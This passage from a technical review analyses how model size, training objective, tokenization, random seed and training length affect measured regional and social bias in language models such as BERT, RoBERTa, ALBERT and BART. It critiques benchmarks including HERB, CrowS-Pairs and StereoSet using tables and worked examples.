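None of these studies measures how bias changes with size in the model families that Li and colleagues compared. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does so for three of the four, but for social groups rather than regional ones. It uses sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", which 307 people had completed. The study divides these people into 16 groups by age, gender, race and education, and measures how often each model's top guess is among a group's most common answers.

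The table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups each model matched best and worst. The last column uses reciprocal rank, which also takes account of words further down the model's list.

| Family | Versions | Gap for top guess | Gap for reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | Base to large | 4.9 to 5.7 | 4.9 to 4.2 |
| BERT (uncased) | Base to large | 4.9 to 6.1 | 6.3 to 6.0 |
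| ALBERT | Base to xxlarge | 4.6 to 6.5 | 3.2 to 3.7 |
| RoBERTa | Base to large | 4.9 to 6.7 | 3.5 to 7.0 |
| GPT-2 | Smallest to largest | 4.9 to 3.6 | 3.7 to 3.2 |
| ELECTRA | Small to large | 10.0 to 9.0 | 7.5 to 6.6 |

For top guesses, the gap widened with size in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and narrowed in GPT-2 and ELECTRA. The ALBERT result is helpful because comparing models within the family avoids the complication of weight sharing. But on reciprocal rank, the gap narrowed slightly with size in both versions of BERT. ALBERT's gap rose to 5.1 in the large version before falling to 3.7.

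The evidence for any of these trends is weak. Five of the 16 groups contained only two to four people, and a gap between extremes depends heavily on small groups with unusual answers. The base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa have different HERB scores but had almost identical gaps for top guesses, so whatever causes that difference had little effect on how evenly they matched these groups.

### Why the effect of size varies

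Some of the studies disagree because they measure different things. Even a small model can learn how often a country appears in the training text, and a larger model is unlikely to learn it differently. This would explain why erasure and the ranking of countries by perplexity vary little with model size.

To stereotype Bavarian speakers, a model has to recognise the dialect, link it with rural life, and link rural life with particular jobs. Extra parameters could help with every step, so size may strengthen subtle associations while leaving simple frequencies unchanged. The results for German dialects fit this idea. Stronger evidence would come from a study that measured erasure and association bias in several sizes of the same model family and found that only association bias grew with size.

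Gaps in accuracy between countries can widen and then narrow as models improve. A very weak model fails for every country, so its gap is small. A somewhat better one succeeds mainly for well-covered countries, and a very good one succeeds almost everywhere. Whether size appears to increase bias therefore depends on how hard the test is for the models in the study.

*CultureForest* (2026) illustrates this with questions about social norms in 53 countries and regions. The easy version is multiple choice. In the medium version, a model judges each of four options separately and must get all of them right. The hard version asks for a free response, scored from −100 to 100. The table compares a smaller and a larger Qwen model on average score and on the gap between the best- and worst-scoring regions.

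| Version | Qwen 2.5 average, 7 to 72 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5 gap | Qwen 3.5 average, 0.8 to 27 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86 to 93 | 20 to 15 | 59 to 95 | 19 to 21 |
| Medium | 16 to 28 | 45 to 35 | 7 to 51 | 17 to 51 |
| Hard | 31 to 42 | 91 to 87 | 18 to 49 | 101 to 78 |

*CultureForest* concludes that increasing model size doesn't reduce the gap and even widens it in the medium version. The gap does triple there from the smaller Qwen 3.5 model to the larger one, but the smaller model gets only 7 percent of those questions right, which leaves little room for any region to fall below the average. In the hard version, the larger of these two models has the narrower gap, and in Qwen 2.5 the gap narrows with size in all three versions.

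Stereotype tests can also give opposite results for the same model family. Bui and colleagues found more bias against dialect speakers in the larger Qwen 2.5 model. *McBE* (2025), a benchmark of social biases in Chinese, reports less bias in larger Qwen 2.5 models in almost all categories, across sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Developers' priorities may partly explain the difference. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work concentrates on sexism and racism and largely overlooks dialect, so a larger model could improve on familiar biases while getting worse on neglected ones.

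Between model families, other differences can easily outweigh size. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 prompts that ask them to choose between regions without giving any grounds for the choice. Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the two least biased, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were the most biased. The study suggests that training after pre-training may account for some of this, but didn't test this. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses HERB among earlier work, still calls it unclear how the severity of regional bias varies across models.

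The effect of model size on a HERB score is hard to predict. A larger model might learn sharper associations between places and descriptions, which would increase the distances between places. It might also recover rare place names more reliably, which would remove some of the distance that comes from the names alone. All four families include larger versions than the ones Li and colleagues scored, so running HERB on BERT-large or RoBERTa-large would take little compute and show which effect is stronger.

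## The case for the training objective

Li and colleagues attribute BART's low HERB score to its training objective, particularly the tasks in which it restored rearranged text. Two other studies, a statistical analysis of 39 models and a comparison of paired models trained on identical text, make it fairly likely that the objective affects measured bias. But they give little support to the idea that learning how sentences relate to each other reduces it.

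### What Li and colleagues propose

Li and colleagues give the explanation in two sentences of the HERB paper and call it a hypothesis. They write that "sentence rotation" and document rotation help BART learn the relationships among sentences, while the other models only learn the context within sentences and distort it into regional bias. By "sentence rotation" they presumably mean sentence permutation, which shuffles the sentences, since the BART paper has no task called sentence rotation.

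They don't explain how this would work inside the model. A model trained only to fill gaps may tie each place name closely to the words beside it. If "pirates" often appeared near "Somalia" in the corpus, the model would learn that link. A model that also has to restore the order of sentences must keep track of what happened first and who did it, so it may rely less on links between neighbouring words.

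But BART is also trained to fill gaps, so it gets extensive training in using the context within a sentence. The shuffling task also doesn't penalise a model for linking Somalia with pirates. And the order of the sentences affects only a few of the decoder's predictions, because once it has written the first word or two of a sentence, it can mostly copy the rest from the encoder.

HERB also tests each sentence on its own, such as "People in Kenya are thoughtful", so a model can't use any skill at ordering sentences. The shuffling task could only lower the score indirectly, by changing what the model learned about words.

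### Document rotation probably played no part

Document rotation is half of the proposed explanation, but Lewis and colleagues describe it only in their trials of base-size models. They say it was meant to teach a model to find the start of a document, which isn't quite the same as learning how sentences relate. The table shows how four of the trial models did after fine-tuning. Higher scores are better on the first two tests, and lower perplexity is better.

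| Damage to the training text | Question answering (F1 score) | Judging whether one sentence implies another (accuracy) | Perplexity on long answers | Perplexity on news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document rotation | 77.2 | 75.3 | 53.7 | 10.6 |
| Sentence shuffling | 85.4 | 81.5 | 41.9 | 7.9 |
| Infilling | 90.8 | 84.0 | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Infilling and shuffling | 90.8 | 83.8 | 24.2 | 5.4 |

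Rotation did worst on all four tests, and Lewis and colleagues report no model that combined it with another kind of damage.

Li and colleagues scored BART-base, whose training recipe is undocumented. Hugging Face mentions only "an arbitrary noising function". In an example on the release page from Lewis and colleagues, BART-base receives "The cat ___ on the ___" and returns "The cat was asleep on the couch", filling the first gap with two words. Infilling is the only task in the trials that trains a model to put several words in one gap, so BART-base almost certainly learned infilling. There is no obvious reason to have also added the task that did worst.

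Sentence shuffling is a more plausible cause, since the large model was trained with it. But the last two rows of the table are nearly identical except on news summaries. Lewis and colleagues noticed this and kept the task in the hope that larger models would learn more from it. None of these tests measures bias, so shuffling might still have affected BART's associations, but a task that made so little difference elsewhere is unlikely to have cut the bias score to a fifth.

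### BERT and ALBERT also learned about sentences

Li and colleagues contrast BART with models that learn only from context within sentences. Of the other three models, only RoBERTa fits that description, because BERT also learned next sentence prediction and ALBERT also learned sentence order prediction, which is like BART's shuffling task but with only two pieces of text.

ALBERT has the highest HERB score of the four models, which is evidence against the hypothesis that tasks like these reduce regional bias. The plain distances fit the hypothesis better, because RoBERTa scores highest on them. But ALBERT still scores 1.6 times as high as BERT on that measure, although its sentence task is harder than BERT's and more like BART's.

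A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that BERT and ALBERT only have to make a yes-or-no prediction about two stretches of text, while BART has to generate the whole passage in the right order. ALBERT also differs from BERT in its shared weights, its longer training and probably its corpus, and any of these could have raised its score enough to hide a benefit from sentence ordering. So ALBERT's result is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

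### The decoder and the missing experiment

BART is the only one of the four models with a decoder, so comparing them can't separate the decoder's effect from the objective's. BART's objective also trains the decoder to copy words it can see, which could lower the HERB score without changing any association.

None of Li and colleagues' experiments varies the objective alone. When they trained BERT further on sentences they considered toxic, they changed the text but kept the masking task.

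Lewis and colleagues' trials come much closer to the experiment needed to test the hypothesis. They trained eleven base-size models with the same code on the same books and Wikipedia text for a million steps each, varying mainly the objective. Comparing the HERB scores of the model trained with infilling and the one trained with infilling plus sentence shuffling would directly test the sentence-order explanation. Comparing their masked language model with the BART model trained with token masking would give a rough idea of the decoder's effect, although that BART model also has to reproduce the unmasked words.

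The release page has only one base-size checkpoint, so somebody would have to retrain the others. Lewis and colleagues ran the trials because published models differ in training data, architecture and resources, which makes it hard to compare their objectives fairly. Comparing published models on bias has the same problem.

### Predicting bias from a model's specifications

Four models are too few to separate the effects of their many differences. Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) examined 39 models in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*. (This is a different Zhou from the one who studied country names in BERT.) They described each model by 30 features and checked which features best predicted its bias.

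All 39 are masked language models. They include BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and many relatives, some of them multilingual and some trained on tweets, legal documents or medical papers. The features fall into five categories:

- **Model size:** parameters (small, medium or large), layers and vocabulary size.
- **Training methods and objectives:** ordinary masking, whole-word masking, next sentence prediction, sentence order prediction, and a task about repeated mentions of the same thing. This category also records whether the model learned by imitating a larger one.
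- **Training corpora:** a yes-or-no entry for each collection of text, along with the general subject area.
- **Tokenization:** byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or SentencePiece.
- **Language:** English or multilingual, and the number of languages.

For the bias scores, Zhou and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, with the attention-weighted version of unmasked likelihood.

They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the bias score from the features. They tried six kinds and chose gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees. The first tree might split the models by size and predict a different score for each group. Each later tree is trained to predict the errors left by the trees before it. Trees can account for combinations of features, such as a tokenizer that affects the score only in large models.

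Gradient boosting was clearly the best of the six methods on CrowS-Pairs, but a single decision tree and a simple linear formula both did better than it on StereoSet.

### How R² can be negative

Zhou and colleagues judged the predictions by R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a model's real bias score, ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average real score. The fraction compares the regression's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0.

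Suppose three models have bias scores of 54, 57 and 60. Guessing the average, 57, for every model gives squared errors of 9, 0 and 9, or 18 in total. A regression that predicts 55, 57 and 59 has a total of 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. One that predicts 58, 59 and 56 has a total of 36, so its R² is 1 − 36/18, or −1. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average, which can easily happen when a regression is tested on models that it wasn't fitted to.

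The table gives the results for the 19 general-purpose English models. With all the features, R² was 0.594 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.652 for StereoSet. Zhou and colleagues then removed one category at a time and also tried each category alone.

| Category | CrowS-Pairs, category removed | StereoSet, category removed | CrowS-Pairs, category alone | StereoSet, category alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.587 | 0.670 | 0.096 | −0.420 |
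| Training corpora | 0.631 | 0.607 | −0.044 | 0.028 |
| Training objectives | −1.010 | −1.300 | −0.180 | 0.319 |
| Tokenization | 0.563 | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.358 |
| Language | 0.589 | 0.646 | 0.000 | −0.004 |

Removing the objectives has by far the largest effect. The published error figures imply that the typical error on CrowS-Pairs rises from 2.7 to about 5.9 points, compared with about 4.2 for guessing the average. Removing the corpora changes very little. This appears to strongly support Li and colleagues, who also ranked the objective above the corpus.

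The results for single features look different. Zhou and colleagues calculated each feature's share of the total contribution to the trees' predictions. Parameter size had the largest share on CrowS-Pairs, at 30 percent, and tokenization had the largest on StereoSet, at 36 percent. These shares don't show whether a feature increases or decreases bias. The paper is inconsistent about whether larger models are more or less biased, and the averages for small, medium and large models differ by only about one point on each benchmark.

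### Most of the objective's effect comes from whole-word masking

The objectives category includes both tasks about words and tasks about sentences, but only the sentence tasks are relevant to the explanation for BART. The table shows the total share for each kind.

| Features | Share of prediction, CrowS-Pairs | Share of prediction, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking and whole-word masking | 29.8% | 28.4% |
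| Next sentence prediction and sentence order prediction | 0.3% | 9.3% |

Sentence-level tasks contribute almost nothing on CrowS-Pairs and a modest amount on StereoSet. Removing next sentence prediction from the features even improved the predictions for StereoSet from 0.652 to 0.765.

The two masking features belong together because they carry the same information. Each model in the list uses either ordinary or whole-word masking, so a "no" for one means a "yes" for the other. This explains why deleting either feature alone barely changes R², while deleting the whole category greatly reduces it.

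Ordinary masking can hide one piece of a word and leave the rest visible. If the tokenizer splits "Tapachula" into several pieces, BERT may have to predict only one of them, and can rely partly on the spelling of the others. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces together, so the model has to predict the name from the rest of the sentence. That might well strengthen the links between rare place names and the words around them, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

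Only two of the 39 models use whole-word masking, and both are versions of BERT-large. They average 59.7 on CrowS-Pairs and 60.8 on StereoSet, compared with 52.6 and 53.6 for the models that combine ordinary masking with next sentence prediction. The second group includes smaller and multilingual models, so the masking method may not explain the whole difference.

These two models can also explain how R² fell so far. Without the objective features, the two BERT-large models with whole-word masking have the same features as their ordinary counterparts, while the rest of the 19 English models still differ in size, tokenizer, corpus or other features. If the regression was trained on one member of a pair and tested on the other, it would predict the wrong score. The test set can't have held more than a handful of models, so one or two such errors could push R² well below zero. This is an inference,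 because the paper doesn't publish the individual scores, but the distinction within these pairs is the only information that the regression lost.

The drop from 0.594 to −1.010 is therefore mostly evidence about two unusual versions of BERT, not a measure of how much objectives matter in general.

If whole-word masking increases bias, it could help explain why ALBERT has a higher HERB score than BERT, since ALBERT masks whole words and BERT-base doesn't. But that effect would make BART's score harder to explain. BART's infilling objective removes runs of tokens, which must often include a complete place name, so BART should be among the more biased models.

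The averages for sentence-level tasks don't support the hypothesis either. On CrowS-Pairs, models labelled as using only masking average 53.7, those that also learned next sentence prediction average 52.6, and those labelled as using sentence order prediction average 57.0. The last figure comes from only two models, both large ALBERT models.

### Why the corpus seems not to matter

Removing the corpus features changed little, but this is weak evidence that the corpus is unimportant, because among the 19 English models, knowing the tokenizer is almost enough to identify the corpus. The model counts in the table are based on the paper's own list.

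| Tokenizer | Books and Wikipedia only | Books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 12 | 0 |
| SentencePiece | 2 | 0 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 0 | 5 |

All five models with byte-pair encoding are RoBERTa or one of its relatives, and they are the only ones listed with the larger corpus. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the corpus features, the tokenizer feature still separated these five models from the rest. The regression therefore lost no information, and there was no reason to expect R² to fall much.

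Similarly, some of the importance attributed to tokenization may be due to the corpus. If RoBERTa's relatives have unusual bias scores because they learned from news and web pages, the trees could capture that effect by splitting on whether a model uses byte-pair encoding. Tokenizer and corpus are confounded, meaning that they vary together and their effects can't be told apart. Separating them would require models that break the pattern, such as a RoBERTa with a WordPiece tokenizer or a BERT trained on RoBERTa's text.

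The list also contains some errors. It wrongly gives a WordPiece tokenizer and next sentence prediction for ALBERT-base-v2, the version that Li and colleagues scored, and for ALBERT-large-v2. It correctly gives SentencePiece and sentence order prediction for the two larger ALBERT models. It lists only books and Wikipedia as the corpus for all four, although Google's release notes mention additional data for version 2.

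Correcting these entries wouldn't remove the overlap. There would be ten WordPiece models, all trained on books and Wikipedia, and nine models with other tokenizers, all probably trained on more than that. But the corrections could change the regression considerably. As listed, SentencePiece and sentence order prediction occur only in the same two models, so they are also confounded.

Other results also suggest that these numbers are unstable. Deleting parameter size alone lowers R² on CrowS-Pairs from 0.594 to 0.381, but deleting the whole size category, which includes parameter size, lowers it only to 0.587. If parameter size were as important as the first result implies, the second deletion should have lowered R² at least as much. When Zhou and colleagues used all 39 models instead of 19, R² with every feature included was only 0.298 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.231 for StereoSet.

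They acknowledge that they may have had too few models to draw firm numerical conclusions. They also note that training models that differ in one factor at a time would be ideal but too expensive.

The analysis has two further gaps as evidence about regional bias. It excludes generative models, so it doesn't cover BART or any other model with a decoder. It also measures social bias in general. Nationality is only one of nine types of bias in CrowS-Pairs, and StereoSet has no separate category for it. A feature that predicts overall scores on these benchmarks might not predict how unevenly a model describes Kenyans and Norwegians.

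### The same text with two objectives

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained models under controlled conditions. Their Ettin suite consists of pairs of models in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share their training text (up to 2 trillion tokens), tokenizer, number of layers and training schedule.

Each pair consists of an encoder, like RoBERTa, trained to fill in masked words, and a decoder, like GPT-2, trained to predict the next word. The two also differ in attention, because the decoder can use only the words to the left of the one it is predicting.

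Weller and colleagues used gender bias as a case study. They checked which pronoun each model predicted in sentences from WinoGender, a test built around occupations. In a sentence like "The plumber told the tenant that ___ van was outside", a model might predict "his", "her" or "their".

The encoders used gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders. Both used male pronouns more often than female ones, and the gap was slightly larger in the decoders. The decoders' use of male pronouns fell steadily with model size, while the encoders showed no clear trend. Weller and colleagues conclude that masked training leads a model to use neutral pronouns in place of female ones.

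Corpus, tokenizer and parameter count can't explain a difference between the two models in a pair, so the paired comparison is much cleaner evidence than the HERB comparison or the regression. It is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's bias only reflects its training text.

The difference could still come from something other than the objective, such as attention. Some of it could also come from the scoring method, because Weller and colleagues had to measure the two kinds of model differently. The encoder filled in a masked pronoun. For the decoder, they compared complete sentences and took the one with the lowest perplexity. A decoder might assign "their" a reasonable probability but assign less probability to the words that follow it, which would count against the neutral sentence.

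A harder task from the same test, working out whom a pronoun refers to, gave less clear results. On the subset of sentences that Weller and colleagues used, the 1-billion-parameter encoder was right 65.8 percent of the time for both female and male pronouns. The decoder was right 50.8 percent of the time for female pronouns and 53.3 percent for male ones. The margin of error is more than four points and random guessing would get 50 percent, so these results don't reveal a gender gap in either model.

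The suite also offers some evidence on how long an objective's effects last. Weller and colleagues trained the decoders on masked words for another 50 billion tokens. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3 percent, the original decoder 88.2 and the converted decoder 87.6, so the extra training did not narrow the gap. If associations between places and descriptions are equally persistent, the objective a model starts with could still matter after someone adapts it to another task. But this test measures ability, and bias may not persist in the same way. Schwöbel and colleagues reduced geographical erasure in GPT-2 with only brief fine-tuning.

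Weller and colleagues left other kinds of bias to future work. Testing for geographic bias would be fairly easy, since they released all the models, the training data and more than 200 intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could give each encoder-decoder pair the country prompts from the erasure studies and compare the results with how often each country appears in the shared corpus. If both models erased the same countries but attached different adjectives to them, the corpus would be the more likely cause of erasure and the objective a more likely cause of association bias.

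Even that experiment wouldn't test Li and colleagues' explanation for BART, because neither model in an Ettin pair was trained to put sentences in order. To test it, someone would need to train two copies of BART on the same text, one with shuffled sentences and one without, and score both on HERB.

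## Why the same corpus can produce different biases

If RoBERTa-base and BART-base did learn from the same text, something else must explain why one has a HERB score 5.6 times as high as the other. The models may associate different things with places, but the score can also vary with the training objective because of how it is calculated, with how the tokenizer splits words, and between two runs of the same training recipe. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly for gender bias. Others follow from HERB's formula but may be too small to matter.

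### Scoring words that the model can see

HERB uses unmasked likelihood, in which the model sees the word it is scoring. The model can give that word a high probability because it copies the word from the input or because the word suits its context. Only the effect of context reflects an association, and the training objective affects how much context contributes to the probability.

BERT's training discourages pure copying, because random replacements make up half of the visible words that count towards its penalty. BERT therefore does best by checking whether the word fits. Suppose BERT would give a word the probability q if it were hidden. The best probability for the same word when visible is then

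P = q / (q + (1 − q)/30,000)

The q in the numerator covers the case where the program left the original word unchanged. The last term covers the case where the program replaced a different word with this one, picked at random from the 30,000 in the vocabulary.

If q for "shrewd" is 0.0001 in a sentence about one country and 0.00001 in a sentence about another, the formula gives 0.75 for the first and 0.23 for the second. An ideally trained BERT would assign the word these different probabilities even though the word is visible in both sentences. The real BERT only approximates this, but the calculation helps explain why unmasked likelihood can detect associations at all. RoBERTa inherited the same masking scheme.

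BART's infilling task deletes words but never inserts wrong ones, so every word in the input belongs in the output. The best strategy is therefore to copy each input word with near certainty, whether or not it suits the country.

The invented country shows how this could affect a score. The original model favours "loyal" for Ostrel and "shy" for Belmark, by the same margin. Suppose another model has learned the same associations but takes 98 percent of each probability from copying and 2 percent from context. For Ostrel, the probability of "loyal" rises from 0.65 to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.65, or 0.993, and the probability of "shy" rises from 0.39 to 0.988.

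| Model | Ostrel, average for "loyal" | Ostrel, average for "shy" | Distance from Ostrel to Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | −0.300 | −0.400 | 0.28 |
| 98 percent copying | −0.0044 | −0.0055 | 0.21 |
| 98 percent copying, less sure of "People" | −0.0253 | −0.0263 | 0.04 |

Copying shrinks the gap between the two averages about a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001. But HERB's scaling step cancels any shrinkage that affects all the numbers equally, so the distance falls only from 0.28 to 0.21.

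The last row adds a small uncertainty unrelated to the place. The model gives "People" a probability of 0.90 in every sentence, perhaps because its decoder has no earlier output to use when it generates the first word. This uncertainty makes up most of both averages, so the vectors for Ostrel and Belmark nearly coincide. The distance between them is a seventh of the original, even though what the model has learned about the two cities hasn't changed.

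So copying could produce a gap as large as the one between RoBERTa and BART, but only if BART's predictions are also consistently uncertain for some word that all the sentences share. Examining the probabilities BART gives to individual tokens would test this.

Some evidence suggests that good copying is not enough on its own to lower the score. RoBERTa-large recovered nearly every visible token in Kaneko and Bollegala's tests, yet RoBERTa-base has the largest plain distances of the four models. The two RoBERTa models differ in size, though, and the recovery rate counts only how often the right token came first, not whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.999. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell by 19 points when the words were shuffled, the largest drop of the three, so it evidently uses context even for words it could copy.

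### Masked and unmasked scores for the same model

Kaneko and Bollegala compared scoring methods and found that the same model can get very different bias scores depending on the method. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the stereotype, across all types of bias.

| Benchmark and method | RoBERTa | ALBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, masked | 65.5 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
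| CrowS-Pairs, unmasked | 62.4 | 53.3 | 52.9 |
| StereoSet, masked | 62.0 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| StereoSet, unmasked | 59.1 | 58.1 | 50.3 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. On StereoSet, ALBERT leads BERT by 1.6 points with masked scoring and by 7.8 points with unmasked scoring. In some categories, the direction of the bias also changes. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences about socioeconomic status, BERT scores the stereotypical sentence higher in 59 percent of pairs with one method and 42 percent with the other.

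One sentence in a pair describes immigrants as suited only to jobs with little human contact, and the other describes Americans that way. Masked scoring gives the sentence about Americans the higher likelihood, while the attention-weighted version of unmasked scoring gives the higher likelihood to the one about immigrants. Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the masked result to word frequency, because "Americans" appears more than twice as often as "immigrants" in a corpus like the one used to train BERT.

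In another test, every word was hidden, so the models could rely on almost nothing except word frequency. RoBERTa still scored the stereotype higher in 65 percent of the pairs aimed at advantaged groups and 37 percent of those aimed at disadvantaged groups. Masked scoring therefore introduces its own distortion, and unmasked scores agreed better with human judgements of which pairs were biased.

Still, a masked version of HERB would be a good test of the copying explanation. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* gives a suitable formula, used with StereoSet:

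score = (1/|M|) × Σ log P(w | U)

Here M is the set of hidden words, |M| is the number of hidden words, w is each hidden word, and U is the rest of the sentence. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2024) presents this formula alongside the unmasked one that HERB uses. In HERB's template, M would be the description alone, so BART couldn't copy it, and the average would no longer include the place name's own probability. If BART still scored a fifth as high as RoBERTa with this formula, copying would be an unlikely explanation. Kaneko and Bollegala didn't test BART, so copying may or may not contribute to its low HERB score.

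### Names cut into different numbers of pieces

RoBERTa and BART share a vocabulary, so their tokenizers can't explain the gap between them. But BERT and ALBERT each use a different tokenizer, and this could affect any comparison that includes them.

The relative lengths of two words, measured in tokens, often depend on the tokenizer. Each StereoSet item pairs a stereotypical word with an alternative, such as "hispanic" and "asian". Kaneko and Bollegala found that, out of 2,106 items, the two words had the same number of tokens in 1,298 with BERT's tokenizer, 1,490 with ALBERT's and 1,509 with RoBERTa's.

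Token counts affect HERB's results because it divides each sentence's total log-probability by the number of tokens. The scaling step would cancel this division if all the descriptions had the same number of tokens. Because the counts differ, a place with a long name can get a different vector from a place with a short one even when the model treats them identically.

Suppose a tokenizer keeps "loyal" and the city name "Ostrel" whole, but cuts "voluptuous" into three pieces and the city name "Quillodin" into four. This time, the model recovers both names equally well and has the same associations with both cities, so the total is −1.5 for a sentence with "loyal" and −2.4 for one with "voluptuous", whichever city it names.

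| City | "Loyal" | "Voluptuous" | Scaled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | −1.5/5 = −0.30 | −2.4/7 = −0.34 | (−0.66, −0.75) |
| Quillodin | −1.5/8 = −0.19 | −2.4/10 = −0.24 | (−0.62, −0.79) |

The vectors are 0.06 apart, although the model does not distinguish between the cities. The distance would be zero if the tokenizer kept both names whole. For comparison, BERT's average distance over all real regions is 0.045.

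The real effect is probably smaller, because half the descriptions in this example are long, whereas most of HERB's 112 descriptions are common words. It should also matter less for the overall HERB score, which depends on a few continent names, than for the plain distances, which include thousands of cities. The effect certainly exists because it follows from the formula, but its size in BERT and ALBERT is unknown. Restricting the test to places whose names all the tokenizers keep whole would remove most of it.

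### Training the same model twice

Some of the differences in HERB scores may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues scored only one checkpoint of each model. Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base 25 times on books and Wikipedia, changing only the random seed. To measure gender bias, they put a small classifier on top of each model and trained it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. They then tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between the classifier's lean towards one gender for each occupation and the occupation's actual gender balance in US employment figures. A score near zero means the classifier's errors don't follow that balance.

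The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although accuracy hardly varied (62.6 percent, plus or minus 1.2). Some of this range came from the classifiers, which also have random seeds, so Sellam and colleagues trained five for each model and averaged their scores. The averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11, which would have been about 0.05 if the pre-training seed made no difference. They also trained 25 more classifiers on each of a few models, and two models still differed clearly, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.57.

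That difference of 0.20 is larger than the effect of a treatment designed to reduce the bias. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models further on text with the genders of pronouns swapped, which lowered the average score by 0.16. Someone who compared one treated model with an untreated one from a different seed could easily have concluded that the treatment did nothing or made the bias worse.

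Individual associations also vary between seeds. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared five runs of BERT that differed only in seed. For each of 923 professions, it used sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The correlation between two runs' results was typically about 0.60, so a profession that leaned strongly male in one run could be close to average in another.

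In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to left-to-right models. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the Pile, using ten seeds for each size. Overall performance was stable across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, which went wrong during training. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

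Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences between the models. A small benchmark with poor questions can turn slight changes in a model into large changes in its score. HERB may have the same problem, as its overall score depends on fewer than 800 sentences.

Seeds seem to matter most where the training data constrains the model least. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their models to judge whether one sentence implies another. Models with different pre-training seeds gave the same answer 90 percent of the time on ordinary test sentences, but 82 percent of the time on sentences built so that a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these harder sentences varied by nearly 20 points between seeds. HERB's sentences may be closer to the second kind, since few of them are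 likely to appear in any corpus.

However, HERB measures how far apart a model's descriptions of places are, not which place gets which adjective. One run could link "thoughtful" with Kenyans more strongly than with Peruvians and another could do the reverse, yet the distance between the two countries might be the same in both. Runs can therefore have correlations of 0.60 and nearly equal HERB scores.

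Sellam and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of how much HERB scores could differ by chance. In that experiment, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the mean. If HERB scores varied by the same proportion, the gap between BERT and RoBERTa would be about one standard deviation of the difference between two such scores, which could easily be chance. The gap between RoBERTa and BART would be more than three standard deviations, which chance is unlikely to explain. But the proportion comes from a different kind of bias and a different measure, so HERB's could be much larger or smaller.

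Sellam and colleagues released all 25 models, so running HERB on them would show how much regional bias varies between seeds. Such variation is well established for gender bias and is likely for regional bias too, though its size is unknown.

### How long training lasts and how often text repeats

Developers can also stop training at different points or repeat some texts more than others. They often describe two models as having the same corpus even when the models differ in these ways.

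Tang and Jiang tested the effect of the stopping point on a RoBERTa model trained for a million steps. They looked only at checkpoints after 500,000 steps and found that the ratio of "he" to "she" kept changing, even though the model's average penalty had levelled off by about 50,000 steps. The ratio's standard deviation was 21 percent of its average for the steadiest profession and 95 percent for the least steady. If "he" is on average four times as likely as "she", the ratio typically varies by about 0.8 for the steadiest profession and 3.8 for the least steady.

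These swings had almost no correlation with how often a profession appears in books, so the amount of text about something doesn't seem to determine what a model associates with it. However, many professions kept roughly the same rank from one late checkpoint to the next, with correlations above 0.8 between some pairs of checkpoints. Stopping a run somewhat earlier or later may therefore change the overall pattern less than restarting with a new seed.

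Stopping training very early would matter more. In the Pythia models, a strong preference for male words appeared suddenly between training steps 100 and 1,000, as the models learned grammatical gender. The models Li and colleagues scored were probably all trained far beyond that stage.

These models also differ in how often they processed each text. RoBERTa processed about 16 times as many sequences as BERT from ten times as much text, so it processed each text at least one and a half times as often. ALBERT-base-v2 probably repeated its corpus much more. It processed an estimated 160 times as many sequences as BERT, so even if its corpus were ten times the size of BERT's, it would have processed each text 16 times as often. The extra repetition and the removal of dropout could both have strengthened ALBERT's associations and raised its HERB score, but this is only a possibility because Li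 and colleagues didn't score version 1.

The only direct evidence on how repetition affects the HERB score comes from further training of BERT on template sentences. The score kept rising with each pass over the same sentences, so repetition can raise it without any new text, at least for a small set of near-identical sentences.

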